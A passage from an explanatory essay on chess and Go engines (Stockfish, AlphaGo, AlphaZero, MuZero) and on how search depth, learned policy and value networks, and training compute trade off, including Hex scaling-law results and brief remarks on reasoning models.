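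Those results suggest that selective search had nearly doubled the useful depth in 15 years. But they cover only one pair of programs, and according to another forum discussion, *Is Stockfish secret simply search depth?*, programs differ in how they count depth and positions. It is safer to compare their strength at equal time.

### A better evaluation from a small network

Until 2020, Stockfish evaluated positions with formulas written by its programmers. Version 12 introduced NNUE, a small neural network designed to run quickly on an ordinary processor. The network's inputs describe where the pieces stand. Since a move changes only a few inputs, the program can update its earlier calculation instead of starting again. When the Stockfish developers switched off these updates in a later version, speed fell by 46%. With the updates on, an evaluation takes less than a microsecond.

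Programmers measure such changes on the Elo scale of playing strength, where a player rated 100 points higher is expected to score about 64%. In the Stockfish developers' very fast test games, version 12 was between 174 and 217 points stronger than version 11, depending on the openings used. The Computer Chess Index (2026), which tests successive versions on one machine, found a gain of 168 points at its fastest time setting and 90 at its slowest.

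Some of that came from improvements to the search, since the last version with the old evaluation already needed only half as many positions as version 11 to reach depth 30. Switching to NNUE then improved the program's judgement of the positions it visited but barely changed how many it had to visit, which was 41 million both before and after.

Stockfish has relied entirely on neural evaluation since version 16.1 removed the handwritten formulas in 2024. Later gains have been smaller but steady. Version 17.1 gained up to 20 points in March 2025. Version 18, released in January 2026, was up to 46 points stronger than version 17, and version 19 gained up to 44 more later that year. Version 19 uses a revised network trained on hundreds of billions of positions.

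### Better software or faster hardware?

Computers became much faster while programs became more selective, so historical chess ratings reflect both changes. Running a modern program on old or slowed hardware helps to separate them. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* did this with Stockfish 8, a 2016 program that still used handwritten evaluation. Its rating was about 3,400 on modern hardware and about 3,000 with the computing power of a 300 MHz Pentium II, a home computer processor from 1997. By the paper's estimate, it would have matched Kasparov on a 486 processor available in 1994.

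By this reckoning, better software could have produced a champion-level program about ten years earlier, or with a hundredth to a thousandth of the computing power. The comparison somewhat overstates what better software alone could have done, because Stockfish's developers refined it with enormous numbers of test games on modern computers, which programmers in 1994 could not have run.

Regan reports a more direct contest, in which a current program on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old program on hardware 50 times as fast.

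The Stockfish developers tested how much extra time version 14 needed to play as well as version 17. When version 17 had 10 seconds per game plus 0.1 seconds per move, version 14 needed about six times as long. When version 17 had 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move, version 14 needed about 16 times as long, a figure extrapolated from tests with up to eight times as much time. If the newer version's advantage were equivalent to a fixed amount of extra depth, and the base of the exponential cost were unchanged, the speed-up would be the same at both settings. Instead, the advantage grew with the amount of search, which is consistent with a lower base, although better evaluation probably contributed too.

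### What a doubling of search adds

For a fixed program, doubling the computation adds a constant fraction of a ply, but each added ply may not add the same strength. Regan recounts that in Ken Thompson's early tests, the chess machine Belle gained about 200 Elo points per ply at shallow depths, but a follow-up found smaller gains beyond depth 7.

In a larger experiment in 2013, the program Houdini 3 played thousands of games against itself, with one side allowed to search twice as many positions per move. The table shows five of the 11 matches.

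| Positions per move | Elo gain | Draws | Wins per loss for the deeper search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 → 4,000 | 303 | 16% | 11.0 |
| 16,000 → 32,000 | 208 | 27% | 6.6 |
| 64,000 → 128,000 | 156 | 38% | 5.2 |
| 256,000 → 512,000 | 134 | 47% | 5.4 |
| 2 million → 4 million | 79 | 61% | 3.6 |

The Elo gain from a doubling fell by about three-quarters between the first match and the last, partly because of draws. A draw gives both sides half a point, so a high draw rate pulls the score towards 50% and makes the Elo difference look small, even if the stronger side almost never loses. Among decisive games alone, the advantage still fell, but by a little under half, from the equivalent of 416 Elo points to 223.

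Later tests with Stockfish show an even stronger effect from draws. The Stockfish developers matched a copy running eight parallel threads against a copy with one. The eight-thread copy was 327 points stronger in games of 10 seconds plus 0.1 per move, but only 179 points stronger with six times as long. The share of draws rose from 25% to 52%. Yet the eight-thread copy won 1,606 games and lost 15 at the shorter setting, and won 476 and lost 3 at the longer one. Those figures show no sign that its superiority declined, though it lost too few games to measure this precisely. In a separate match at the longer setting, eight times as much thinking time added 218 points, or about 73 per doubling.

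Testers can reduce the number of draws by starting games from positions that favour one side and having each program play both sides. Stockfish 17's lead over version 14 shows how much this matters:

| Starting positions | Lead at 10 seconds + 0.1 | Lead at 60 seconds + 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 108 | 72 |
| One side ahead | 165 | 164 |

As both programs get more time, the newer version's lead shrinks by a third in games that start from balanced positions but hardly changes in games that start from unbalanced ones. The Stockfish developers also calculate a measure based on pairs of games, which depends much less on the choice of openings. By that measure, the lead grows with time for both sets of positions, from 155 to 205 for the balanced ones and from 185 to 221 for the unbalanced ones.

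Draws may eventually limit how high chess ratings can go. Regan considers a program that can draw some fraction of its games against any opponent, even a perfect one. If it draws 90% and loses the rest, it scores 45%, so no opponent can earn a rating more than about 35 points higher by playing it. Today's best programs already draw nearly all their games from balanced positions against opponents of similar strength, especially with longer time limits. Ratings from such games could therefore level off even if deeper search still found better moves.

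## What do learned policy and value networks take out of the search?

Chess programmers used knowledge of the game to decide which moves their programs should search less deeply, and until 2020 Stockfish's developers also wrote the formulas that evaluated positions. The same approach failed in Go. Go programs reached professional level only when they could learn both kinds of judgement, using a policy network to estimate which moves are worth considering and a value network to estimate who will win.

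### Why alpha-beta failed in Go

Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 × 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) estimate that Go has about 250 legal moves per position and that a game lasts about 150 moves. Their figures for chess are 35 and 80. The full tree therefore has about 250^150 lines of play for Go, a 360-digit number, and about 35^80 for chess, a 124-digit number.

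The number of moves only partly explains the failure. Perfectly ordered alpha-beta would have a base of √250, or 15.8, so a billion positions would cover 7.5 plies of Go, compared with 11.7 plies of chess. A seven-ply search is still useful if the program can tell who is ahead at the end of it. Counting the pieces gives a rough answer in chess, but in Go every stone is worth the same. The result depends on which groups will survive and how much territory they will hold, which may not become clear for dozens of moves. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), no scientist found successful heuristics for Go, so programs had to learn the knowledge instead.

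Before that, Go programs improved by using simulated games to estimate the value of a position instead of evaluating it directly. The program played quick, partly random moves for both sides until the game ended, repeated this many times, and averaged the results. Each of these playouts follows a single line without branching, so the computation it needs grows only in proportion to the length of the game. Programs that combined playouts with a search tree, a method known as Monte Carlo tree search, reached strong amateur level. But the average result of games played this way is often a poor guide to what good players would achieve.

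### How AlphaGo divides the work

Silver and colleagues trained the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, on 30 million positions from games played on an internet server. In new positions, the network's first choice matched the expert's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. A program can therefore search only the few moves the network rates most probable, out of about 250 legal moves, and still usually include the one an expert would play.

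To train the value network, the researchers copied the policy network and improved the copy by having it play against its own earlier versions. The improved copy then played 30 million games against itself, and the value network learned to predict the winner from one position in each game. The researchers used only one position per game because successive positions differ by a single stone but share the same result, and a network trained on complete games memorised the outcomes. That network's error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. With one position per game, the errors were 0.226 and 0.234.

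The policy network reduces the b in b^d, the number of moves the search considers at each step. The value network reduces d by letting the search stop long before the game ends. Chess programs had been able to stop early since the 1950s because they had usable evaluation functions. In Go, a single evaluation by the value network was almost as accurate as playouts in which the improved policy network chose every move, and it took 15,000 times less computation.

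The improved policy network won more than 80% of its games against the original, which was trained to predict human moves, yet AlphaGo played better when the original guided its search. The researchers' explanation is that people choose from a varied set of promising moves, while the improved network concentrates on a single best one. A policy network therefore seems to help the search more by proposing several good moves than by picking the best one.

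AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, and in October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. In that match it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, though it still used playouts alongside the value network. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a simpler program, AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, used no playouts, and had one network that produced both the move probabilities and the value.

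### How the program chooses a line to search

AlphaGo Zero builds its search tree one position at a time. Each step, known as a simulation, starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the program updates its averages for every move along the path. On the way down, it always takes the move a with the highest value of

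Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a)).

This rule is a version of PUCT, a formula that balances moves with good results against moves that the search has neglected. The symbols have the following meanings:

- s is the position, and a is one of its legal moves.
- N(s,a) is the number of earlier simulations that played a from s, and Σ_b N(s,b) is the total for all the moves at s.
- Q(s,a) is the average value that those simulations returned, from the point of view of the player to move. It starts at zero.
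- P(s,a) is the probability that the policy gives to move a.
- c is a constant that sets how much the program explores.

Suppose a player has three moves, A, B and C, and the policy gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Values run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, and c is 1. At the start every score is zero, and the program breaks the tie by taking the most probable move.

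| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Line followed | Value from the network | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | +0.1 | A: 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A, then reply A1 | −0.3 | A: −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.14 | B | +0.4 | B: 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.17 | B, then reply B1 | +0.3 | B: 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.20 | B, then reply B2 | +0.2 | B: 0.30 |

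Move A looks acceptable at first, but the position after the reply A1 is bad for the player, so the average for A falls below zero and the program switches to B. The program chooses the opponent's replies by the same formula with the signs reversed. If the policy gives B1 a probability of 0.6 and B2 a probability of 0.4, the program tries B1 first. B1 turns out badly for the opponent, so in the fifth simulation it scores 0 against 0.4 for B2, and the program tries B2.

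When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits, which here is B. It has not tried C. If the averages stayed at −0.1 for A and 0.3 for B, it would first try C in the 17th simulation. It would try less probable moves much later, because the score of an untried move grows only with the square root of the number of simulations. In this example, it would first try a move with a probability of 1% after almost 1,000 simulations, and one with 0.1% after about 90,000.

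The policy delays moves to which it assigns a low probability but does not rule them out, and a long enough search eventually tries them all. Deeper in the tree, however, each position receives only a small share of the simulations, so in practice the program may never try a strong move there if the policy gives it a low probability.

### AlphaZero against Stockfish

AlphaZero applied the same method to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported a match against Stockfish 8. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reported a longer match under different conditions. AlphaZero ran on TPUs, chips that Google designed for neural networks.

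| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's speed, positions per second | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Stockfish's speed, positions per second | 70 million | 60 million |
| AlphaZero's hardware | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs and 44 processor cores |
| Stockfish's hardware | 64 threads, 1 GB table | 44 processor cores |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game + 15 seconds per move |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |

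Chess programmers objected to the conditions of the first match. Stockfish had a fixed minute per move, so it could not save time for difficult positions. The version was about a year old, and it played without a library of prepared openings. Its 1 GB table for storing earlier results was also small. At 70 million positions per second, Stockfish visits 4.2 billion positions in a minute, which leaves only about a quarter of a byte for each.

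The second match addressed most of these objections. Stockfish could manage its own time and had as many processor cores as in the computer-chess championship it won in 2016. AlphaZero also won matches against the newest development version of Stockfish and against a version with a strong opening library. The hardware is still hard to compare because AlphaZero depends on TPUs, which Stockfish cannot use.

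AlphaZero scored 57% in the second match, a lead of only about 50 Elo points, but it won 26 games for every one it lost. It also beat Stockfish with a tenth of the thinking time, examining about one ten-thousandth as many positions. In shogi, it won 46% of its games against the champion program Elmo with a hundredth of the time, examining about one forty-thousandth as many positions. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) estimate in *AlphaZero* that a human grandmaster is even more selective, considering only hundreds of moves per decision.

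The 2017 preprint also suggests why earlier attempts to combine neural networks with alpha-beta did badly. Networks occasionally make large errors, and minimax tends to carry the largest ones up to the root because it selects an extreme value. AlphaZero averages the values below each move, so many of the errors cancel out. Silver and colleagues concluded that their results cast doubt on the belief that alpha-beta was inherently better for chess. But alpha-beta has since worked well with learned evaluation in Stockfish, and *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes Stockfish 17 as the strongest chess program.

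### Fewer positions, more arithmetic

AlphaZero examines relatively few positions but does far more computation for each one. Its network has 20 blocks and stores 256 numbers for each square, according to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019). A standard block has two layers, and each layer calculates 256 new numbers for every square from the 256 old ones on that square and on each of its eight neighbours. That takes 64 × 9 × 256 × 256 multiplications, or about 38 million. All 40 layers take about 1.5 billion multiplications per position and about as many additions.

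Stockfish performs a few thousand operations per position. In the 2018 match, it examined 60 million positions per second on 44 cores. If each core ran at 3 GHz, each position took 2,200 clock cycles, or about 4,400 instructions at two per cycle. By this estimate, AlphaZero performed almost 700,000 times as many operations per position. Since it examined a thousandth as many positions, it performed roughly 700 times as many operations in total, and about 70 times as many when it had a tenth of Stockfish's time.

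These figures are rough, and they count different kinds of operations. A TPU performs huge numbers of identical, low-precision multiplications at once, so each one takes very little time. Stockfish's instructions are more varied and often depend on the result of the one before. Even so, the gap is large enough to show that AlphaZero searched fewer positions without doing less arithmetic. AlphaGo also searched fewer positions and spent more computation on each. Its policy network took 3 milliseconds to choose a move, 1,500 times as long as the simple policy it used for playouts.

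The extra computation the networks need for each position matters less if they also lower the base of the exponential, because a deep enough search would then take less computation overall.

The matches cannot show whether the networks lower the base, because they compare the programs at a particular strength and over a limited range of budgets. Suppose that a perfectly ordered exact search of chess examines a billion positions to reach 11.7 plies, and that a program with learned networks gets equally good results from a million. The networks might have saved a fixed 3.9 plies, or they might have lowered the base from 5.92 to 3.27. To look twice as far ahead, the exact search would need 10^18 positions. The program with networks would need 10^15 if the saving is fixed, or 10^12 if the base is lower.

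Telling these apart would require measurements at several depths or board sizes, and the matches used only the standard boards. The closest evidence is an experiment in the 2017 preprint that varied the thinking time, starting from 40 milliseconds per move. AlphaZero's rating rose faster with more time than Stockfish's or Elmo's. A lower base could produce this pattern, but so could other differences between the programs. For example, if Stockfish used the same 1 GB table as in the match, the lack of memory would have hurt it more in longer searches.

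### How well the networks play without search

AlphaGo Zero can also play without search, by choosing the move to which its network gives the highest probability. Silver and colleagues rated this version at 3,055 Elo and the full program, with five seconds of search per move, at 5,185. The 2,130-point gap implies that the network alone would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program. But better training had made a single network evaluation almost as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which searched on 176 graphics processors and was rated only 89 points higher.

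Search adds less in chess, at least by this measure. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) compared several programs with and without search, including Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor to AlphaZero. They also trained their own search-free program using a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They trained it on 15.3 billion evaluations of individual moves, each of which Stockfish 16 produced in 50 milliseconds. The table shows the results of their tournament and the share of 10,000 chess puzzles that each program solved.

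| Program | Network evaluations per move | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1 | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | about 30 | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero with search | 400 | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | 1 | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | about 30 | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela with search | 400 | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Search-free transformer | about 30 | 2,299 | 95.4% |
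| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | not applicable | 2,711 | 99.8% |

The programs with about 30 evaluations evaluate the position after each legal move and pick the best move, without considering the opponent's replies. Increasing the search from one evaluation to 400 added 693 rating points for AlphaZero and 566 for Leela, or 65 to 80 points per doubling. In Go, AlphaGo Zero could run at most about 20,000 simulations in five seconds at the speed of its training games, so it gained about 150 points per doubling. The comparison between the two games is only approximate, because the ratings come from different groups of players and draws compress the differences in chess.

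The transformer reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people. It could not have done this by memorising positions, since almost every game soon reaches a position that was not in its training data. Against other programs online, it was rated only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do, and that people often resign lost positions while programs play on.

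The transformer has trouble finishing games that it is winning. Several moves may all look certain to win, and without a plan the program can switch from one to another. The researchers therefore let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all were rated above 99%, so even this program relied on search at the end of some games. The transformer's input also leaves out earlier moves, so it cannot detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw.

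Playing this way also takes a lot of computation. The network has 270 million adjustable numbers and uses most of them for each of the 79 symbols that describe a position and a move. Evaluating 30 legal moves separately therefore takes about 640 billion multiplications per turn. AlphaZero's search of 400 positions takes about 600 billion. With nearly the same amount of arithmetic, AlphaZero with search was rated 171 points higher, although Ruoss and colleagues caution that differences in training and input make such comparisons unreliable.

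Later search-free programs use computation more efficiently. The Leela team's *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a transformer designed specifically for chess. According to Ruoss and colleagues, it plays better than their own networks of similar size and needs fewer operations. Its developers show it handling positions that call for long-term judgement, such as fortresses, where the weaker side can hold a draw indefinitely behind a solid defence. In 2025, *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* repeated the approach with Stockfish 17 as the teacher and tested the network on positions unlike those it had learned from.

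### When more search stops helping

The value of extra search also depends on how accurately a program can predict the results of its moves. MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues developed after AlphaZero, searches with a learned model of what each move leads to instead of the rules of the game. In Go, it kept getting stronger as its thinking time rose from 0.1 to 10 seconds per move, and it did as well as AlphaZero, which searches with the real rules. In 57 Atari games, the gains from extra search were much smaller and levelled off at around 100 simulations. The researchers suggest this was because MuZero's model was less accurate there. Its policy already played these games well with a single simulation.

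Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) measured the benefit of search during training separately from its benefit during play in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They tested MuZero on eight tasks, including Go on a 9 × 9 board, puzzles, video games and simulated robots. On their scale, an untrained program scores 0% and the full MuZero scores 100%. A version that looked only one step ahead when learning, and never searched when choosing moves, had a median score of 47%. Using a deeper search only to improve the learning targets raised this to 69%, and using it only to choose moves during training raised it to 67%.

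Neither of those versions searched during testing, so the gains came entirely from better training. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that search is most useful while a program is learning. They also found that planning just two steps ahead during training worked surprisingly well, even in Go. A strong network may therefore need little search during play partly because its training used so much.

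## Does training remove the cost of search or pay it in advance?

AlphaZero's network learned which moves are worth examining by playing 44 million games of chess against itself, with a search before every move. Training may therefore have only moved the computation earlier. Alternatively, the network may have learned patterns that apply to huge numbers of positions, so that it stores far less than the searches it replaces. The two possibilities lead to different predictions for larger boards.

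### How search results become network weights

Self-play training repeats two steps. The program plays against itself, searching before each move, and records how often the search visited each option. It then adjusts the network so that the probabilities it assigns to moves before searching are closer to those visit frequencies. The next search starts from these improved probabilities and can find stronger moves.

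In the previous section's example, the policy gave moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the five simulations tried A twice, B three times and C never. The new targets are therefore 0.4, 0.6 and 0. Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero to minimise

(z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

Here z is the result of the game and v is the network's prediction of it. For each move a, π(a) is the move's share of the search's visits and p(a) is the probability the policy gives it. The last term penalizes large values of θ, the network's adjustable numbers. In the example, the middle term starts at 0.93 and reaches its minimum of 0.67 when the policy's probabilities match the search's visit shares. The network then gives B the highest probability without searching. Random noise in the starting probabilities makes self-play occasionally try neglected moves like C.

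In *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026), an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the robotics researcher Eric Jang says that if a network learns to predict the outcome of 1,000 simulations, the next 1,000 begin roughly where the previous ones ended. He adds that improvement isn't guaranteed, because if the network misjudges who is winning in late-game positions, the search carries those errors back to earlier moves and may choose a worse move than the first guess.

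In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) tested how far a trained network can replace search. They used Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. Their search program used no neural network and ran 10,000 simulated games before each move. They recorded its results for 400,000 positions on a 9 × 9 board and trained a network to reproduce them. Without any search, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search program.

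The network was even more useful as a guide to further search. A program that combined the network with search won 97% of its games against the original search program, although running the network halved the combined program's speed. Doubling the number of simulations in the original program gave it a win rate of only 56%.

As the network learns more of what search would find, additional search adds less. *Policy Gradient Search* (Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues, 2019) measured the benefit of 800 simulations per move at three stages of training on 9 × 9 Hex. Search added 481 Elo points near the start, 244 about halfway through and 171 at the end. Some of this decline may be due to the small board, since search cannot improve on perfect play. In full-sized Go, *ELF OpenGo* (2019) reports that doubling the search still added about 200 Elo points to a fully trained network.

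### When does training pay for itself?

If training takes T units of computation and reduces the computation per move from s to n, it breaks even after T/(s − n) moves. Training the Hex network took 400,000 searches, and each move it plays replaces one search of the same size. If running the network takes almost no computation, it breaks even after 400,000 moves. This leaves out the computation needed to fit the network and find positions to train on. The first 100,000 positions came from separate games with 1,000 simulations per move. If those games averaged 40 moves, they required as much computation as the 400,000 searches and raise the break-even point to 800,000 moves.

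AlphaZero's training took far more computation. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 TPUs for nine hours to play 44 million chess games, while 64 newer TPUs trained the network. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours. Self-play used 162 million chip-seconds in total. Each search ran 800 simulations and took 40 milliseconds, so if each chip handled one search at a time, the chips completed about 4 billion searches, or 92 per game, which is a plausible number of plies.

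The 2018 match offers a searcher of roughly equal strength, because AlphaZero still beat Stockfish 8 with a tenth of its thinking time. A break-even calculation needs several assumptions:

- The network in the 2018 match cost as much to train as the 2017 version.
- Four TPUs cost as much to run as Stockfish's 44 processor cores.
- Stockfish takes a minute per move, and AlphaZero plays equally well in six seconds.
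- The 64 newer chips, failed training runs and the development of both programs cost nothing.

AlphaZero then saves 54 seconds on four chips, or 216 chip-seconds, per move. After 750,000 moves, or about 19,000 games of 40 moves each, it has saved as much compute as its training used. If Stockfish took only a second per move and AlphaZero a tenth of a second, this would take 45 million moves.

The answer depends heavily on the price of the hardware. By the previous section's estimate, AlphaZero performed about 70 times as many arithmetic operations as Stockfish, even with a tenth of the time. If every operation cost the same, AlphaZero would be more expensive to run and could never recover the money spent on training. It saves money only because TPUs make its kind of arithmetic cheap.

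The computation needed for training can also fall without any change in the game. Jang credits KataGo, an open-source Go program from 2020, with cutting the computation needed to train a strong Go program from scratch 40-fold. Jang estimates that training one now costs a few thousand dollars in rented computing.

### Hex on seven board sizes

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how the compute needed for training grows with the size of the problem, which a break-even point on one board cannot show. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style programs on Hex boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, with networks ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training and had them play one another, with a 64-position search before each move. The best versions also played MoHex, a search program that plays perfectly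 on boards of up to 9 × 9, to fix the rating scale. Perfect play counts as zero Elo, so weaker programs have negative ratings.

For each board size, Jones plotted the best rating that any program achieved with a given amount of training. The curve is flat at first, while programs play no better than at random. It then rises in a straight line, and levels off at perfect play. On the rising part, Jones's fitted equation is

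Elo = 510 × log₁₀(C) − 430 × n − 4,400,

where C is the number of operations used in training and n is the number of rows. Ten times as much training adds about 500 points on every board. A program with twice its opponent's training wins about two-thirds of their games.

Setting the rating to zero gives the training needed for perfect play, log₁₀(C) = 8.6 + 0.84n. Each extra row multiplies the training needed by 7, whether the goal is perfect play or a fixed distance below it, such as 200 points. The table compares the equation's results with the number of ways to fill the board if each cell can be empty, black or white.

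| Board | Training operations for perfect play | Arrangements of the board |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 2.0 × 10⁴ |
| 5 × 5 | 7.0 × 10¹² | 8.5 × 10¹¹ |
| 7 × 7 | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| 9 × 9 | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 4.4 × 10³⁸ |
| 13 × 13 (extrapolated) | 3.9 × 10¹⁹ | 4.3 × 10⁸⁰ |

On the smallest board, training uses millions of operations per arrangement, so solving the game outright would take much less computation. On the 7 × 7 board, training uses about one operation for every 700 million arrangements. This comparison makes training look better than it should, because a good search, such as MoHex's, also avoids most arrangements. In addition, Jones tested perfect play in matches, which does not require the right move in every possible position.

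The training required grows exponentially with the number of rows, but more slowly than exponentially with the number of cells, which is also the number of plies in the longest possible game. Each added row increases the training required sevenfold. Going from 3 × 3 to 4 × 4 adds seven cells, so the increase is a factor of 1.32 per cell, while going from 8 × 8 to 9 × 9 adds 17 cells, so the factor is 1.12 per cell. If training only replaced a fixed number of plies of an exponential search, the factor per cell would not keep falling.

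The solvable board size still grows only with the logarithm of the amount of training. Ten times as much training adds 1.2 rows, and a thousand times as much adds 3.6. Jones's programs reached perfect play on the 9 × 9 board in just under three hours on one graphics card. If the trend continued, a 13 × 13 board would take about 7,000 hours.

Curves fitted to the smaller boards predicted results on the larger ones well, and the predictions improved as Jones included more boards. The exact growth rate is less certain. When Jones rated programs by their results against a single strong opponent, the fitted coefficients implied a factor of nearly 10 per row instead of 7. Jones reports that the training needed to do better than random play grows by a factor of 4 per row, but the main fitted coefficients imply about 2.

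*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports that ratings also rise with the logarithm of training in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. Of the two studies, only Jones's varies the size of the board.

### Exchanging training for search

Jones also varied the amount of search during play on the 9 × 9 board, from one position per move to 512. With ten times as much training, a program could reach the same rating with about a fifteenth of the search, down to a minimum of one position per move. At that rate, a program that searches 64 positions per move could keep its rating without searching if it had about 34 times as much training.

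Jones had expected search during play to need much less compute than training and was surprised that the two traded off so evenly. Jones's explanation is that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might arise.

Jones's exchange rate also determines how best to divide computation between training and play. Suppose a program uses T units of computation for training, then plays M moves with S units of search per move. The total is T + M × S. Under the exchange rate, S is inversely proportional to T^1.18, so the total is lowest when T = 1.18 × M × S. About 54% of the computation then goes to training and 46% to play. This split is the same for any number of moves until search reaches its minimum of one position.

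Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who previously built poker programs, argues that search during play can replace enormous increases in model size. In his lecture slides *RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026), he recalls that research teams in the annual computer poker competition mostly competed by building larger models. In 2015, his team's program lost to four professionals over 80,000 hands. He then discusses the value of planning during play and a second match against professionals in 2017, which his team's new program won.

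According to the notes to Latent Space's 2025 interview with Brown, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a unit of computation during use is worth 1,000 to 10,000 times as much in model size. The hosts present this as common knowledge, not as an experimental result. A rough check is possible in Go, although it measures training instead of model size. AlphaGo Zero gained 2,130 points from a search of at most about 20,000 simulations. If training added 510 points per tenfold increase, as in Hex, the network would need about 15,000 times as much training to match that gain. Jones's exchange rate for search gives about 4,500 times. Both calculations extend the Hex results far beyond the range that Jones tested.

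Reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem in writing before answering, make this exchange harder to measure. A simple way to use more computation is to generate many answers and take the most common one. Brown's slides show that this raised the score of Google's Minerva model on a mathematics test from 33.6% to 50.3%, but the gains stopped before 100 answers. Later models learned to reason at greater length. According to the slides, OpenAI's o1 worked for seconds, o3 for minutes, and a model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours. By 2026, systems built around such models could work for days or weeks.

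In these models, training can increase the amount of search instead of replacing it. As DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the model's answers became both longer and more accurate. Training may still reduce the cost later. Brown suggests that an ability that costs a million dollars to use today might cost $100 next year.

Training and search can't replace each other at the same rate in every case, because search needs some knowledge to work with. Brown told Latent Space that extra thinking would have done almost nothing for GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019. He added that a model that doesn't know someone's date of birth can't work it out by thinking longer.

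### Stored searches or shared patterns?

If training mainly does the work of search in advance, the computation it needs should grow with board size about as fast as that of the searches it replaces. Jones's results partly support this, since each added row multiplies the training needed by a constant factor. The even exchange between training and search is also consistent with it. Jones compares the results to a simple game in which players draw random numbers in proportion to their computation and the highest number wins. In that game, as in Jones's results, a player with twice the computation of its opponent wins two-thirds of the time. This suggests that training might amount to trying out more strategies, although Jones accepts that the match could be a coincidence.

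If networks mainly learn shared patterns, the compute needed for training should rise much more slowly with board size, because a larger Hex board has the same rules and many of the same local shapes. The networks' small size supports this view. Jones found that a network with about 500,000 parameters was enough for perfect play on the 9 × 9 board, which has 4.4 × 10³⁸ arrangements. Anthony and colleagues' network matched a 10,000-simulation search after seeing 400,000 positions, so it must have applied what it learned to positions outside its training data.

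Knowledge can also carry over between board sizes. Jang says that much of what a Go network learns about who is winning on a 9 × 9 board also applies to a 19 × 19 board when the network trains on both. Knowledge does not carry over between games with different rules. *Learning to Play* notes that a network trained on chess or shogi cannot play Go well, even though AlphaZero uses the same learning method for all three.

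A network might learn a way of searching as well as patterns or results. In episode 38.3 of the podcast AXRP (2024), Erik Jenner discusses research that found evidence of look-ahead inside a chess network that chooses its move in a single pass. But the number of layers limits how many steps such a network can perform in sequence. Jang finds it remarkable that about ten layers can approximate a deep search.

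The Hex results fall between the two predictions. The training required grows far more slowly than the number of arrangements, which suggests that the networks exploit regularities in the game. But it still grows exponentially with the number of rows, so large boards need far more training than small ones despite those regularities. Search may also help a trained network more on larger boards. In the 2019 Hex experiments, 800 simulations added 123 points to a fully trained AlphaZero-style network on the 9 × 9 board and 269 on the 13 × 13 board, though the smaller board leaves less room for improvement, which could explain some of the difference.

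Jones's factor of 7 may overstate how fast training compute has to grow with board size. Jones trained a new network from scratch for each size, so no network could build on what another had learned on a smaller board. The networks were also fully connected, so they had to learn the same local shape separately in each part of the board. AlphaZero's networks apply the same calculation everywhere and can reuse what they learn about a shape wherever it appears. If shared patterns account for most of what a network learns, reusing them across positions and board sizes should bring the factor well below 7. Reuse should barely change the factor, though, if training mainly stores the results of separate searches.

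## Does a better heuristic lower the base or only shorten the depth?

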